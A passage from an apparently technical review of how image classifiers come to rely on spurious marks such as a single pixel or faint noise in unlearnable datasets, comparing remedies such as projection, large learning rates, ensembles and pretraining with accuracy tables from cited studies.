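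Treating all classes alike is essential. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues also tried subtracting each class's average image from its members, but accuracy on the one-pixel data was only 12.62%. After the subtraction, the marked pixel is exactly zero in every image of its class and still varies in the others, so the network can still use it to predict the label.

| Alteration of every training image | Ordinary training (%) | Adversarial training (%) | Projection (%) |
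|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.37 | 87.16 | 90.16 |
| One-Pixel Shortcut | 15.35 | 11.77 | 87.94 |
| Class-wise random noise | 10.03 | 86.36 | 90.37 |
| Class-wise error-minimising noise | 14.49 | 85.56 | 89.98 |
| Four coloured regions | 10.32 | 85.74 | 86.87 |
| Sample-wise error-minimising noise | 24.56 | 85.64 | 65.17 |
| Adversarial noise | 7.96 | 85.32 | 14.74 |
| Autoregressive noise | 13.77 | 84.09 | 13.03 |
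| One pixel and error-minimising noise | 20.11 | 12.22 | 39.43 |

The 87.94% for the One-Pixel Shortcut is the best result for any of these remedies, and only about 2 points below the result for projected clean images. The method required no clean data and little extra computation. Results were similar for a vision transformer, which rose from 21.58% to 72.80%, compared with 74.14% for projected clean images.

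Projection fails when a linear classifier cannot isolate the mark. On images with autoregressive or adversarial noise, the classifier learns patterns that resemble those it learns from clean images, so the projection removes image content and leaves the noise.

The projection also removes one direction per class, which matters more when there are many classes. On clean CIFAR-100, it reduced accuracy from 74.14% to 26.78%. When the images contained class-wise random noise, accuracy after projection was 51.23%. The noisy images probably did better because the linear classifier had learned the noise, so the projection removed that. On clean images the classifier could learn only content, so the projection removed content instead.

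This projection would probably not remove the grey squares of Decoy MNIST. The square can be in any of four corners, so a linear classifier should give all four about the same weight, and the projection would then remove only their sum. For a 3, the square has shade 180 and the other corners are 0. Subtracting the average of 45 from each leaves 135 in one corner and −45 in the others, and a nonlinear network can still read the shade from the largest value. Projection can therefore fail to remove even a visible decoy if its position varies.

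### Large learning rates

Raising the learning rate is simpler than the remedies so far, which change the images or slow down some layers. In *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility*, Barsbey, Prieto and colleagues (2025) trained networks at constant learning rates until they fitted the training data perfectly, then tested them on images in which the spurious feature no longer predicted the label. Higher rates gave higher accuracy on many datasets and architectures, as long as training remained stable. On coloured digits, accuracy differed between the best and worst rates by about 4 points for a fully connected network, 23 for a ResNet-18 and 31 for a ResNet-50.

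In their explanation, the network learns the spurious feature first. A large learning rate makes its outputs grow quickly, so it becomes very confident in its predictions. Most of these predictions are right, but the few counterexamples with a wrong mark produce confident errors and therefore a very large loss. Those images then dominate the gradient and push the network away from the spurious feature. At a small learning rate, the network can keep the spurious feature and memorise the exceptions.

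A two-class example shows the size of the effect. Suppose the network follows the mark with a margin of *k*, so the loss is log(1 + e^(−*k*)) on images where the mark is right and log(1 + e^*k*) where it is wrong. If 2.5% of the images have a wrong mark, as in the coloured digits, those images account for about 10% of the total loss at *k* = 1 and 95% at *k* = 5. Barsbey and colleagues prove more generally that the ratio of the two losses grows exponentially with the scale of the outputs.

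At full coverage there are no counterexamples, so this mechanism cannot work. All the synthetic datasets in these experiments contained between 2.5% and 25% counterexamples, so the results don't show whether a large rate helps in some other way when there are none.

The available evidence suggests that changing the training does not work better than shortening it. Wu and colleagues' networks came to rely on the pixel at a starting learning rate of 0.1, which is also the large rate in one of Barsbey and colleagues' main comparisons. For most datasets in which every training sample was altered, peak accuracy was higher when smaller rates were allowed, the opposite of what Barsbey and colleagues found. Whether the training data contain counterexamples can explain the disagreement.

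Hidayat's bachelor's thesis, *When Do Deep Ensembles Improve Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* (2026), used a constant rate of 1.0 at full coverage. Each image showed a digit as a black silhouette on a photograph, and each digit had its own set of photographs. After training a small convolutional network, Hidayat gave the digits backgrounds from other classes. With very few photographs per digit, the network followed the background almost every time. Accuracy was 37.5% with four photographs per digit, 71.3% with eight and over 91% with 32. A single fixed pixel is at least as simple as one fixed photograph, so a large rate alone would hardly prevent reliance on it.

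Hidayat mainly asked whether averaging the predictions of several networks helps. With eight photographs per digit, averaging eight networks raised accuracy from 71.3% to 88.4%. With four photographs per digit, accuracy reached only 42.1%, and with fewer, averaging made almost no difference. Averaging can cancel errors that differ between networks, but networks that all follow the same decoy make the same errors.

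### Starting from a pretrained network

The evidence is mixed on whether pretraining makes the decoy less useful to a network. It should, because a pretrained network can recognise image content before it sees the first decoy. But Wu and colleagues' ResNet-18 came to rely on the pixel despite being pretrained on clean CIFAR-10. They report neither its accuracy nor the learning rate.

Li, Xu and colleagues (2026) found in *When Priors Backfire* that pretraining greatly weakens most unlearnable datasets. They started with networks pretrained on ImageNet, replaced the output layer, and trained all layers on altered images at a learning rate of 0.001. The alterations changed each pixel value by at most 8 brightness levels. The table shows clean accuracy for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. With unaltered training images, the pretrained network reached 84.10%.

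| Alteration of every training image | Random starting weights (%) | ImageNet weights (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Transferable noise | 10.67 | 82.72 |
| Robust error-minimising noise | 15.18 | 74.46 |
| Noise from a universal generator | 41.34 | 65.70 |
| Error-minimising noise | 16.42 | 61.82 |
| Small colour blocks | 13.54 | 54.20 |
| Game-theoretic noise | 13.25 | 23.17 |
| BAIT | 10.18 | 14.40 |

The benefit of pretraining depends on what the network learned from it. With error-minimising noise, a network pretrained on CIFAR-100 reached 48.58%, while one pretrained on house numbers reached only 28.33%. The benefit also shrank steadily as Li and colleagues replaced more of the pretrained layers with random ones.

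The last row shows an alteration they designed to defeat pretraining. They adjust the noise for each class until a pretrained network assigns any image carrying it to that class. This noise is as faint as the others, so pretraining does not protect against faint marks in general. It helps when the network responds more strongly to the image's content than to the mark.

The choice of pretraining data cannot explain why Wu and colleagues' network did worse. If anything, their network had the greater advantage, because it had already learned the target task, while Li and colleagues' networks had learned a different one and started with a new output layer. Malhotra and Bowers also started from ImageNet weights, and their networks relied completely on a single pixel.

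A more likely explanation is the strength of the mark, since early layers tuned to photographs probably weaken faint noise more than a strongly coloured pixel. Consistent with this, Li and colleagues found that the pretrained network became more accurate for several kinds of noise when either of the first two groups of layers was frozen, and less accurate when later groups were frozen. Dang and colleagues, also using faint noise, likewise found that freezing early layers worked better than freezing later ones.

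The learning rate may matter as well. Li and colleagues used a rate of 0.001, a hundredth of the usual starting rate for training a ResNet-18 from scratch, and a lower rate keeps the network close to its pretrained solution for longer. In the two-feature model, making the decoy ten times fainter multiplies the number of steps it needs to take over by about a hundred, and so does making the learning rate a hundred times smaller. Together, the two changes would delay the takeover by a factor of about ten thousand, so fine-tuning could end long before it happens.

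If this explanation is right, pretraining delays reliance on the decoy but doesn't remove the cause. Early stopping should then work much better than it does from random weights, because a pretrained network starts with many useful features of image content. By testing frequently on clean validation images, one could keep a checkpoint from before the network came to rely on the pixel instead of those features.
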